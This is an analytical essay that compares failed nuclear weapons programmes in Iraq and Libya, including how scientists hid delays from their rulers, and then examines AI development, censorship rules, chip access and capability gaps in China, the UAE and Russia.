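Saddam probably hoped that Osirak would one day help him get a bomb, but he had not organised an effort to build one. The work lacked direction, according to The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*. The reactor was also a poor source of plutonium because, as Bernstein points out, its highly enriched fuel contained little uranium-238, the isotope that turns into plutonium. American documents described in The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear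 reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear ambitions* (2021) suggest that the European builders had already contained the risk.

Iraq had good scientists. Jafar Dhia Jafar, a physicist from a prominent family, had studied at the University of Birmingham and came home only because the university would not give him a post. Saddam's police arrested and tortured Hussain al-Shahristani, another of the programme's leaders, because they thought he had departed from the doctrine of the ruling Baath party. When Jafar tried to defend him, they put Jafar under house arrest. Beria, by contrast, had overlooked Yulii Khariton's suspicious background because he could not replace him.

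### The secret programme after the Israeli strike

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak. Saddam personally released Jafar in early July 1981 and asked him to lead a secret bomb programme, according to the physicist Richard Wilson, who visited Osirak in 1982, in Institute for Public Accuracy's *Israeli Attack on Iraqi Nuclear Facility Began Weapons Program*. Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* reports that Saddam also committed to a tenfold increase in scientists and money at Tuwaitha.

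Without a reactor to make plutonium, the Iraqis turned to enriching uranium. Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and a bomb needs a much higher proportion. Jafar's team used electromagnetic separation, in which a machine turns uranium into a beam of charged atoms and bends the beam with a magnet. The lighter uranium-235 atoms curve more sharply than the rest, so they land in a different place, where operators can collect them. The Americans had used such machines, called calutrons, during the Second World War.

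The work went slowly, and Jafar was partly to blame. In *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013), a set of reviews of Jacques Hymans's book on nuclear programmes, Gaurav Kampani writes that Jafar insisted on a device called a Penning ionisation gauge at the centre of the process instead of the proven calutron method. Jafar could persist with this poor choice because he had Saddam's backing and a largely free hand. He also kept information in separate compartments and restricted contact between specialists, who might otherwise have found one another's mistakes.

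### How the scientists hid their delays

In 1985 the leading scientists promised Saddam a major breakthrough by 1990 but did not specify what it would be, which made their progress hard to measure. By 1987 they knew they would miss the deadline. They shouted at one another and reorganised the programme, but nobody told Saddam. When they could no longer deny the delays, they blamed another agency.

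Saddam knew no nuclear science. He realised that his scientists were not telling him everything, according to Good Authority's *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons* (2016), but he had no institution that could audit them. He had divided his government among competing agencies, which helped to keep him in power, but in the nuclear programme it led officials to spend whole days in meetings blaming one another. Beria had given two Soviet teams the same problem and compared their answers, whereas Saddam heard rival excuses and did not know enough physics to judge between them.

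Secrecy kept out anyone else who might have warned Saddam. In the Iraq chapter of *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, Hymans recalls that the IAEA's head of safeguards called Iraq's record "exemplary" not long before the weapons programme was exposed, and that American intelligence had missed more than half of the main weapons sites. If the programme could be hidden from foreign inspectors, its true state could also be hidden from Saddam, who, unlike Angola's president, had no foreign partners or lenders with their own figures.

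A little algebra shows why harsher punishment would not have helped. Suppose that a scientist who admits a delay suffers a penalty *A*. One who hides it suffers a heavier penalty *B*, but only if someone finds out, which happens with probability *p*. The scientist will hide the delay whenever

p × B < A.

If the penalty for a discovered lie is ten times the penalty for confessing failure, lying is still the better choice as long as the chance of discovery is below 10 per cent. Doubling both penalties leaves that threshold the same. To encourage honesty, the ruler has to make discovery more likely or punish honest failure less, as Kim Jong Un did when he told his rocket engineers not to lose heart. Saddam had let his police torture a leading scientist, and he had little means of detecting a lie about physics.

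The Iraqi scientists only had to fear the next meeting more than a distant deadline. Unlike the vizier in Egorov and Sonin's model, they did not need an enemy's bribe, nor did they have to want Saddam to fall.

### Saddam's son-in-law in charge

The scientists made a serious mistake in blaming an agency that belonged to Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law. Saddam responded by putting Kamel in charge of the nuclear weapons programme. Kampani dates Kamel's control to 1987.

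Kamel was notoriously brutal to his employees and threatened to imprison anyone who deliberately delayed the work. He never carried out the threat, likely in part because he could not easily replace his staff. Deliberate delay was also hard to prove, and the threat gave everyone a reason to collect evidence that somebody else was at fault.

Kamel had no technical training either. Bernstein writes that he repeatedly announced absurd deadlines, and that the scientists kept him happy with technical reports he could not understand. Saddam now received his information through one more person who could not check it and who, unlike an outside inspector, would share the blame if the programme failed.

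Kamel's position in the family did at least let him take risks that would have been dangerous for anyone else. Saddam had forbidden the programme to seek help abroad. Kamel ignored the ban and bought equipment from Germany and other countries, and the work began to make some progress. A manager without his connections might have obeyed it and waited years for Iraqi factories to make the same parts.

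Saddam may have chosen him for loyalty over competence, but he proved to be neither competent nor loyal, despite his family ties. In August 1995 he defected to Jordan, which led to major revelations about the Iraqi programme. He returned to Iraq the following year and was killed.

### Kuwait and the crash effort

Saddam invaded Kuwait in August 1990, apparently because of Iraq's economic troubles. The timing was bad for the nuclear programme, which had only recently begun to progress. Saddam expected a war with a coalition led by the United States, and the programme began a crash effort to produce a weapon. It planned to take highly enriched uranium from research-reactor fuel under IAEA safeguards, because Iraq's own enrichment machines had produced almost none.

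That autumn Kamel falsely told Saddam that they were on the threshold of having nuclear weapons. Imad Khadduri, an Iraqi nuclear scientist, found another example in a 1990 report to Saddam when he was copying Jafar's secret papers to an optical disc in 1991. He told The Washington Times (2003) that the report was so cleverly worded that a reader could easily have believed Iraq had made a couple of kilograms of enriched uranium. It had made a couple of grams, and a bomb would have needed about 18 kilograms. The report's writers could mislead Saddam without stating a plain falsehood, which gave them some protection if he ever asked an expert to read it.

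The coalition's bombing in early 1991 stopped the work. The IAEA later removed the reactor fuel and found that the Iraqis had diverted none of it.

Experts disagree about how close Iraq came to building a nuclear weapon. Braut-Hegghammer thinks it would most likely have had one by the mid-1990s if Saddam had stayed out of Kuwait. Kampani credits Hymans with showing that Iraq never came close before 1991. These views may be more compatible than they sound, since the first concerns where the programme was heading and the second what it had achieved. But Braut-Hegghammer's forecast assumes that an organisation that had missed its own deadline by years would have met the next one. Imported equipment makes that plausible but far from certain.

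Iraq's scientists never got a second chance to build a nuclear weapon. The Iraq Survey Group looked for banned weapons after the 2003 invasion. *Nuclear*, a volume of its 2004 report, opens with an instruction from Saddam to keep the nuclear scientists together so that they could pool their skills. But one of them, Sabah Abdul Noor, told The Washington Times that they were "totally scattered" and watched by inspectors.

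### Libya's empty laboratories

Gaddafi took power in September 1969 and first tried to buy a finished bomb. In 1970 his deputy, Abdessalam Jalloud, asked China to sell one, and Libya reportedly approached India as well. Neither country sold Libya a bomb. *To Join or Not to Join the Nuclear Club* (Braut-Hegghammer and Perkovich, 2013) also describes Libyan payments to Pakistan's nuclear programme in the 1970s, which seem to have brought little more than some training.

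Libya therefore needed its own scientists, and it had very few. During the 1970s Gaddafi dismantled most of the country's institutions in what he called a cultural revolution, aiming to create a "stateless state". Unlike Saddam's government, which had too many agencies, Gaddafi's had hardly any that could plan a long project or train people for it. Egyptian experts at Tajoura, the main nuclear centre, recalled having to persuade the regime to send students abroad. Those who came back formed a capable group, but one far too small to run a weapons programme.

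The IAEA, which helps its members with civilian nuclear work, sent instructors to teach nuclear physics and engineering. According to Bernstein, they gave up because nobody came to the lectures. Some of Tajoura's staff stayed away because of the commute, and others took second jobs because their pay was poor. The regime had no replacements, so it could not simply dismiss them. Much of the work depended on foreigners, especially Egyptians, who in effect went on strike during Libya's brief war with Egypt in 1977 and apparently won better conditions.

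Libya's facilities were as poor as its staffing. Telephones and photocopiers did not work, and when laboratory equipment broke, nobody knew how to repair it. Technicians left other equipment unopened, fearing that the unsteady electricity supply would ruin it. The Soviet Union provided a research reactor, but the Libyans could not filter its cooling water properly, and sand clogged the pipes.

Gaddafi had some oversight, at least on paper. A committee at Tajoura reportedly met every week, and he promised it whatever it needed. But Tajoura's greatest shortage was of physicists, and money could not supply them quickly. Training one takes most of a decade and requires a university, whereas a new centrifuge can arrive by ship in a few weeks.

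### Centrifuges from the black market

Libya began experimenting with centrifuges in 1980. In 1984 A. Q. Khan, whose network also supplied North Korea, offered to sell it enrichment technology, but the Libyans declined because they thought, probably correctly, that they could not use it. Libya also hired a European expert to develop a centrifuge, but he left in 1991 or 1992, allegedly without getting a single machine to run.

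The Libyans accepted a later offer in 1991, but United Nations sanctions, imposed in 1992 because of the bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie, stopped Khan's network from delivering. In 1997 they placed a much larger order, for a complete plant with 10,000 centrifuges, for $100 million to $200 million. The plant was supposed to produce enough uranium for several bombs a year. Khan's network also gave them drawings for a weapon in 2001 or 2002.

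Libya still lacked the people to run such a plant. One reason to order it anyway was that a ready-made factory seemed to need fewer experts. Another, according to the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb*, also by Braut-Hegghammer, was that some officials allegedly made money from the black-market deals. They would have gained from each purchase whether or not the machines worked.

In late 2003 Libya agreed with the United States and Britain to give up its nuclear weapons programme. It told the IAEA that it had built no industrial-scale enrichment plant and produced no enriched uranium (IAEA 2008). Gaddafi wanted an end to sanctions and better relations with the West. *They Will Laugh at Us*, a study of the pressure on Libya, argues that a deal became possible only after the United States stopped trying to overthrow him.

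Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam and the programme's last head, Matuq Muhammad Matuq, both told Braut-Hegghammer that Libya had been five years from a bomb. She considers this clearly unrealistic, though she had written in 2013 that the programme was rapidly approaching the operational stage. Perhaps Gaddafi's circle believed the estimate because nobody had corrected it. But the two men also had reason to exaggerate what Libya had given up, since many Libyan officials felt cheated by the deal when she interviewed them in 2005 and 2006. Other officials told her there had not been much of a programme.

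### Too much interference or too little supervision

Iraq and Libya fit a wider pattern of nuclear weapons programmes becoming slower and less successful, even though nuclear knowledge had spread. All seven countries that tried to build nuclear weapons between the 1940s and the 1960s succeeded, in seven years on average. Of the ten that tried after 1970, only three had succeeded by the time Hymans wrote, and those three took about seventeen years.

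Hymans's *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012) attributes the slowdown to bad management. He argues that scientists work well when the government gives them ample resources, lets them control how they work and wins their commitment, usually by appealing to national pride. A ruler who relies on orders and threats destroys the professional spirit the project depends on. Laws and established procedures restrain rulers from meddling in states with strong institutions, but there is little to stop them in what Hymans calls neo-patrimonial states, where personal power overrides formal rules. In a passage quoted in Foreign Policy in Focus's *When Nuclear Weapons Programs Fail to Ripen*, he writes that every decision in such states becomes political, resulting in sloth, corruption and "endless blame shifting".

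Iraq fits the theory less well than Hymans suggests. Kampani objects that Saddam mostly left his scientists alone from 1981 to 1987, yet they had made little progress when Kamel arrived. He thinks Iraq's shortage of trained people and its weak industry mattered more. He also sees more political interference in Mao's bomb project, which succeeded, than in Saddam's.

Another reviewer, Matthew Fuhrmann, points out that the Soviet Union, under a neo-patrimonial regime, had the second most efficient nuclear project in history. He adds that Hymans dismisses rival explanations too quickly, especially how badly a ruler wants the bomb.

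Hymans replied that institutions create tendencies but do not determine the outcome. Saddam always controlled the scientists, he wrote, but the control became suffocating only under Kamel. In China, Nie Rongzhen had prevented such control. Hymans also accepted Kampani's description of neo-patrimonial rule as a "necessary but insufficient condition" for failure. Even "necessary" may be too strong, because South Korea's project also failed and the country is not on Fuhrmann's list, drawn from Hymans's data, of neo-patrimonial states that sought the bomb. The list does include India, which Hymans regards as having had strong institutions. Hymans admits that his numerical measure is crude, but a theory about institutions needs a reliable way to tell strong ones from weak ones.

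Braut-Hegghammer's evidence supports Kampani on supervision. She found that neither ruler closely monitored his programme and that the scientists usually ran it themselves. The scientists needed somebody competent to check their work and stop them from pursuing failing methods.

Her explanation has difficulties too. According to VCDNP (2017), a disarmament centre in Vienna, she told a seminar that both programmes failed mainly because neither leader made the bomb his top priority. Saddam was at war with Iran for most of the 1980s, and Gaddafi faced coup attempts and an Islamist uprising in the 1990s. But low priority is a different cause from weak institutions, and Libya had both, which makes their effects hard to separate there. Bernstein, who admired the book, questioned whether Saddam consistently wanted a bomb or mainly wanted others to think he might get one.

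I think Hymans and Braut-Hegghammer describe two parts of the same problem. Saddam could frighten people who knew what had happened to Shahristani without interfering every day. Fear gave them a reason to hide bad news, and weak supervision let them get away with it.

### Air strikes, war and sanctions

Saddam's nuclear ambitions survived Israel's 1981 strike, since his secret programme began after it. Some people nevertheless credit foreign governments with keeping the bomb from him. The political science blog Duck of Minerva quotes the claim that the strike halted his ambitions for good, but also cites Dan Reiter, who calls its success a myth. Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, concludes that the attack set off a weapons programme that had not previously existed but also forced the Iraqis to use a harder and slower method. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*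 warns that a strike may halt a programme for a while and then drive it underground.

The war of 1991 is much better evidence for the power of outside force. It ended the crash effort, and the inspections and sanctions that followed dismantled the programme permanently, which is why Saddam had no bomb in 2003. But none of this explains why, before the war, ten years of work and about a billion dollars had produced only grams of enriched uranium.

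Sanctions also mattered in Libya, where they blocked Khan's first delivery and their cost gave Gaddafi a reason to bargain. But his programme had been failing for two decades before the United Nations imposed them, and it had achieved little even after Khan's network resumed deliveries.

### What Iraq's other weapons reveal

After 1981 Iraq had most of what the successful bomb projects had, including generous funding, foreign technology, secrecy and an able physicist in charge. These were evidently not enough, and secrecy probably did harm by hiding the delays.

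Kampani asks why Iraq managed to produce ballistic missiles and chemical weapons when it could not enrich uranium. This is as much a problem for Braut-Hegghammer's theory as for Hymans's, because the missile and chemical programmes had the same ruler and the same fragmented government as the nuclear programme, and in the late 1980s Kamel's ministry supervised all three.

Iraq's missile and chemical weapons programmes did better than its nuclear programme partly because they were easier. Its engineers could start from working Soviet missiles, and poison gas needs far less industry than a nuclear bomb. The war with Iran also let Saddam see whether the weapons worked.

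| Project | What the ruler could set against his subordinates' reports | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet atomic bomb | Stolen American documents, competing teams and a test after four years | A working bomb in 1949 |
| Iraqi missiles | Test flights and attacks on Iranian cities | Missiles that reached Tehran in 1988 |
| Iraqi uranium enrichment | Very little, apart from the excuses of rival agencies | A couple of grams by 1990 |
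| Libyan uranium enrichment | Deliveries of equipment, which did not show whether it worked | No enriched uranium by 2003 |

A bomb project has to run for years before it has a bomb to test. To check its progress before then, Saddam needed a second, independent group of physicists to watch his scientists weigh their enriched uranium, but Iraq had barely enough physicists for one group.

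## AI developers in China, the United Arab Emirates and Russia

Most of the well-known Chinese AI models are open-weight, which means that the developer publishes the numbers that make up the trained model so that anyone can run and test it. Saddam Hussein, by contrast, could not find out how his own scientists were doing. The Chinese models are built by companies that compete for customers with them. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Russia also develop AI largely in the open, through companies and institutes close to the ruler. By most measures none of the three countries has frontier AI, the most capable general systems at a given time, though China is only months behind.

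### Who builds China's models

DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that used AI to trade shares. The fund's founder, Liang Wenfeng, set up DeepSeek in 2023 and at first financed it from the fund, so he had no outside investors to please. Yang Zhilin, who has a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University, founded Moonshot in Beijing the same year. Alibaba, the e-commerce group that Jack Ma and his partners started in 1999, develops the Qwen models and later invested in Moonshot.

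Liang has preferred recent graduates of Chinese universities to experienced staff. In 2025 Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution found that more than half of about 200 researchers named on DeepSeek's papers had studied and worked only in China. Mao's bomb project had relied on people with foreign doctorates who chose to come home, but China can now train many of its own experts.

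These companies depend on money from customers and investors, and on the Communist Party's goodwill, which can change quickly. No single official protects them as Zhou Enlai protected the bomb designers. In October 2020 Jack Ma criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Within two weeks the authorities stopped the share sale of Ant Group, the payments company he controlled, and in April 2021 they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion. By February 2025 the party needed private technology companies again, and Xi Jinping invited Ma and Liang to a televised meeting with business leaders. The government has since defended DeepSeek abroad, as *China opposes US restrictions on DeepSeek* (China Daily, 2026) reports.

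### Rules on answers, travel and ownership

Since August 2023 any company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public has had to uphold "core socialist values". A technical standard issued in February 2024 set numerical thresholds for this. Before using a source of training data, a company must take a sample and reject the source if more than 5 per cent of the sample is illegal or harmful, which includes content that threatens the party's rule. It must also test that the finished model refuses at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of a set of permitted ones. The second limit discourages developers from making models that refuse everything that sounds political.

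China's 2023 rules on generative AI do not apply to models that a company develops without offering them to the public there. Researchers can therefore build and study a model before they have to make it comply with censorship requirements.

Since early 2026 leading AI specialists at private Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, have needed official permission to go abroad. In September the authorities began telling some executives in AI and chipmaking that their spouses and children also needed permission, even for short trips, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by InternetUA. Monitor's *Največji strokovnjaki za umetno inteligenco ne smejo potovati v tujino* (2026) reports that some leading researchers had already faced such limits for years.

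The government had in mind the recent loss of Manus, an AI company with Chinese founders. Meta, the American owner of Facebook, had bought it for $2 billion, and Beijing made Meta undo the deal. Travel limits may keep today's experts at home, but Bloomberg also thought they might persuade ambitious younger people to leave early in their careers, before anyone considers them important enough to stop. Nobody has yet measured either effect.

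The party also has a formal place inside companies. Its constitution calls for a cell wherever three or more members work, and company law requires employers to accommodate it. In 2023 a state-backed fund bought 1 per cent of an Alibaba media subsidiary, and small stakes of this kind can carry a board seat. There is little public evidence that party cells influence research at DeepSeek or Moonshot. The role of regulators is easier to observe. In September 2026 China's internet regulator was checking whether the two companies had forwarded their users' requests to Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic.

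### Chips for Chinese companies

Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the American ban on advanced chips and had never been money. High-Flyer had bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the United States restricted their export in October 2022. DeepSeek then trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with those restrictions and that the United States later banned too. The company put the cost of the final training run at $5.6 million, excluding earlier experiments, salaries and the chips themselves.

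The United States has since both loosened and tightened its policy. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to export some chips to China by having officials consider each application instead of presuming refusal. Exporters still need a licence to supply the most advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips are going to a third country. Chinese companies have got round this by renting time on chips that others own abroad, which Lambert (2026) discusses in *Podcast #21* as the "remote access loophole". In November 2026 the newsletter ChinaTalk argued that an American rule on remote access would slow China's AI.

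Domestic politics can make the shortage worse. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on chips from Huawei, a Chinese company. After repeated technical failures, DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for running the finished model. The release was late. If the newspaper's unnamed sources were right, this is one of the few cases in which a political preference delayed a leading Chinese model.

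### How far behind China is

Most estimates of China's lag in AI measure the time between an American model reaching some level of capability and a Chinese one matching it. The American government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has published several, and independent analysts have published others.

The most recent estimate, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026), measures each model's lag from the day a publicly sold proprietary model first reached its score on an index of many tests. By this measure, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December, because the gap grows daily until someone releases a better open model. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind in the spring. It also judged GLM-5.2, released in June by Z.ai, a company founded by researchers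 from Tsinghua University, to be level with an American model from the previous December (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). Epoch AI, a research group, finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023. By contrast, Stanford's AI Index, as quoted in Business Today (2026), concludes that the gap has "effectively closed".

| Source | What it compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
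| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro with proprietary models | 93 days |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with American models | About 6 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | The best models of each country | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Stanford's AI Index, March 2026 | The best models of each country | 2.7 per cent in score |

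The choice of tests explains part of the disagreement. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about two months behind. CAISI committed to a list of tests in advance and included some it had never published, so no developer could have prepared for them. On a well-known set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96. On an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, they scored 44 and 78 per cent.

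CAISI combines its results with a method that psychologists developed for school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on the difference:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

On CAISI's scale, every extra 200 points roughly triples a model's odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time. A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in what a model can do. CAISI is part of the US government, which competes with China, but its figure is close to Epoch AI's average.

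Some of China's speed may also depend on American models. American developers accuse Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger one's answers. In July 2026, British and American government testers found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was better at cyberattacks than GLM-5.2 but far worse than the leading American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be the reason. Soviet physicists had a similar advantage when they copied the American bomb. Copying helps a follower catch up, but it would be of little use to a developer that had taken the lead.

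### What censorship does to a model

CAISI asked Kimi K2 Thinking, a Moonshot model from November 2025, politically sensitive questions in four languages. Its answers agreed with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points about 26 per cent of the time in Chinese and 7 per cent in English. The same model scored 93 per cent on competition mathematics problems, slightly above OpenAI's GPT-5. Heavy censorship in Chinese evidently did not stop it from being good at mathematics, but there is no uncensored version to show whether the censorship had any effect.

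In February 2025, the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 model to answer questions on about 300 censored subjects and reported that its scores in mathematics and reasoning hardly changed. This suggests that the censorship added at the end of training had done little harm to these abilities. This comparison cannot measure what the model lost when DeepSeek filtered the original training data.

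Censorship may also make a model worse at tasks unrelated to politics, such as coding. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek's R1 the same programming tasks many times with different background details. The code contained serious security flaws 19 per cent of the time when the request had no political content, and 27 per cent when the code was supposedly for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike did not think DeepSeek had done this on purpose. It guessed that the model had learned to associate such words with something bad, and that this affected the code it wrote. The experiment covered only one model, and a Chinese engineer would rarely mention Tibet when asking for code.

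These tests cover only finished models. The effect on research would be harder to see, because it would consist of questions researchers chose not to ask.

### Whether DeepSeek and its rivals are enclaves

DeepSeek could be called an enclave, exempt from the ordinary rules, because Liang picks his own staff and projects, whereas the party chooses the heads of large state companies and moves officials from post to post. He has also become famous without suffering what happened to Jack Ma, and the government publicly supports him.

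However, Liang has the same freedom to hire as any other private employer, including his competitors. The regulator investigates DeepSeek, the censors test its chatbot, and the exemption for unreleased models applies to everyone. Recruitment on ability is not unusual in China either. About 3.7 million people qualified to sit the national civil service examination for 2026, which offered some 38,000 posts. Mattingly found that even in the army, leaders looked for both skill and loyalty in ordinary times.

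DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba are not pockets of effectiveness, because they are not public organisations and the state around them is not generally incompetent. Their success suggests that an autocrat with a large private sector may not need a pocket of effectiveness to get good AI, because he can let companies compete and then restrict the winners. The rulers of the UAE and Russia have fewer companies to choose from, and they have closer ties to the main ones.

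### The ruling family and G42

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, a member of Abu Dhabi's ruling family, chairs G42, the UAE's main AI company. He is the brother and national security adviser of the country's president, Mohamed bin Zayed. He also chairs MGX, a state-backed fund that invests in AI, and the council that sets Abu Dhabi's AI policy. G42's investors include the Abu Dhabi state fund Mubadala, the American investment firm Silver Lake and Microsoft, according to Jiemian's *阿布扎比AI企业G42据悉考虑融资数十亿美元* (2026).

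By Egorov and Sonin's reasoning, the president should be wary of a brother with authority over security, money and AI, because such a brother is well placed to profit from treason. The family seems to limit the danger by sharing out power. In March 2023 the president made his son crown prince and Tahnoon deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi. Saddam's choice of Hussein Kamel shows that kinship does not guarantee loyalty, but Tahnoon has more to lose from a dynastic crisis than Kamel had.

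The people below him are mostly foreigners. Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, grew up in China and studied in the United States. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which opened in Abu Dhabi in 2020, hired its president, Eric Xing, from Carnegie Mellon and charges its students no fees. The state's Technology Innovation Institute also recruits researchers from around the world. High pay and good equipment attract them, and long-term residence visas help keep them. Foreign scientists without relatives or followers in the country are of little use to anyone plotting against the regime. But they can leave easily, and the UAE has no large supply of local specialists to replace them.

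The institute had an early success with Falcon 180B, which it trained on Amazon's computers and released in September 2023. The model briefly led a popular ranking of open models. Two years later the university and G42 released K2 Think, a model for solving problems in several steps, built on one of Alibaba's Qwen models. By December 2026 the leading open-weight models in Raschka's comparison were Chinese and American. When G42 joined an alliance of open-model developers started by Nvidia, Peng Xiao said that "frontier open models are essential" (Combs, 2026, *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*). They are clearly essential to the UAE, which has built on other developers' open models.

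Criticism of the ruler is a crime in the UAE, but no one seems to have tested Emirati models as CAISI tested Moonshot's, so the effect of political loyalty on their quality has not been measured. Loyalty to the United States has had a clearer drawback, because G42 had to give up Chinese partners.

### American chips for the UAE and their conditions

G42 used to work with Huawei and invest in Chinese technology companies, and American officials feared it would pass advanced chips to China. By early 2024 it had said that it was removing Huawei's equipment and had sold its Chinese investments. In April 2024 Microsoft announced it would invest $1.5 billion in G42. The Jerusalem Post's *Secret CIA mission reportedly boosted US-UAE AI cooperation* relays a Wall Street Journal report about Jonny Gannon, a former CIA officer who first investigated G42's links with China and later helped Abu Dhabi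 meet American security demands.

The US and UAE governments agreed on a much larger supply of chips in May 2025. The agreement reportedly let the UAE import 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42, and the first batch arrived in May 2026, according to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*. G42 is leading construction of a ten-square-mile data centre campus in Abu Dhabi, with OpenAI, Nvidia, Oracle and Cisco as partners.

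In July 2026 the American government went further and let some buyers in the UAE have advanced chips without a licence. The conditions are in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026):

- Emirati government agencies qualify, but state-owned corporations, contractors and bodies that live on government grants do not qualify automatically.
- Two Emirati companies qualify. Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* names them as G42 and its subsidiary Core42.
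- Both must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again for approval.
- American officials intend to look favourably on applications involving MGX, which otherwise still needs licences.

In September G42 was in early talks about either selling a majority of its shares to an American company or creating a new American company, but it had not decided, according to Eastmoney's *阿布扎比G42据悉考虑引入美国控股股东 以确保获得先进AI芯片* (2026). The UAE's ruling family may therefore have to give up formal control of its main AI company to keep getting advanced chips. Saudi Arabia did the opposite when it bought out Aramco's American owners.

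Critics of the arrangement in the United States fear that G42 could rent computing power to Beijing, according to *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026). *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the favourable treatment of MGX, which had made a $2 billion investment using a digital currency from a company linked to Donald Trump's family. Another president or Congress could change the rule, so the UAE's AI industry depends on foreign politicians as well as the country's ruling family.

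### Sber, Yandex and the war

Russia's two main AI developers are Sber, the bank also known as Sberbank, and Yandex, which runs the country's leading search engine. The state owns just over half of Sber, and its head, German Gref, has known Vladimir Putin since the 1990s. Putin speaks at Sber's annual AI conference, where in November 2025 he said that Russia could not allow itself to depend on foreign language models and called for a national body to direct the work. Sber therefore has a patron in Putin, as Korolev had in Khrushchev, and a profitable banking business to fund its research.

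Yandex had no such protection. Its co-founder Arkady Volozh resigned in June 2022 after the European Union sanctioned him, and in August 2023 he called the invasion of Ukraine "barbaric". The company's Dutch parent sold the Russian business in July 2024 for 475 billion roubles, about $5.4 billion, to a group of managers and Russian investors. The Russian government required foreign owners to sell at no more than half the market value.

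Volozh kept about 1,300 employees and some businesses outside Russia, including a data centre in Finland. These became Nebius, which rents out computing power for AI. In September 2025 Microsoft agreed to pay Nebius at least $17.4 billion over several years, more than three times the price of the whole Russian business. Nebius could buy Nvidia's chips and sell to American customers, so the difference reflects the effects of the war and sanctions more than those of political loyalty alone. It still shows what some of Yandex's former engineers and managers could do once they had left.

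In December 2022 Russia's minister for digital development, Maksut Shadayev, said that about 100,000 IT specialists had gone abroad that year, roughly a tenth of the workforce in the industry's companies, and that most of them still worked for Russian employers. The government tried to keep the rest with tax relief, cheap mortgages and deferment of military service, and it excused many from the mobilisation of September 2022. Shadayev had no reason to exaggerate the losses, but his figures cover all IT workers. There are far fewer able AI researchers, and losing a few hundred of them could do more damage than the total suggests.

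Chips are probably the tighter limit. Nvidia stopped sales to Russia in March 2022, and Russian chip designers lost access to the Taiwanese factory that made their processors. Gref said in 2023 that graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, were the hardest equipment to replace. Smugglers and middlemen supply some. Bloomberg found trade records showing that an Indian pharmaceutical company shipped 1,111 Dell servers with advanced processors, worth about $300 million, to Russia between April and August 2024. Such purchases are expensive and uncertain, and come without the manufacturer's support.

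Russian developers have saved computing power by building on Chinese work. Yandex started training YandexGPT 5 Pro, released in February 2025, from the weights of one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Sber's much larger GigaChat 3 Ultra, released with open weights that November, has a design close to DeepSeek's, though Sber said it trained the model from scratch. Both companies focus on the Russian language, where foreign developers have less data and less interest. Neither has come near the top of international rankings. British company Tortoise Media's 2024 Global AI Index ranked Russia 31st of 83 countries.

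The Russian companies' assistants avoid many questions about politics and the war. As in the UAE, nobody has shown that this makes them worse at other tasks. The visible political damage came from Putin's decision to invade Ukraine, which led people to leave and brought sanctions that keep out chips.

### Evidence of secret state projects

There is little public evidence that any of these governments is running a secret project to build frontier AI. China's armed forces use AI, but the available evidence suggests that they adapt models from commercial developers. In 2024 researchers from institutions including the army's Academy of Military Science published a paper on ChatBIT, a tool for military questions that they had built on Llama, an open model from Meta. The most secret work would not appear in a journal, so a separate project could still exist.

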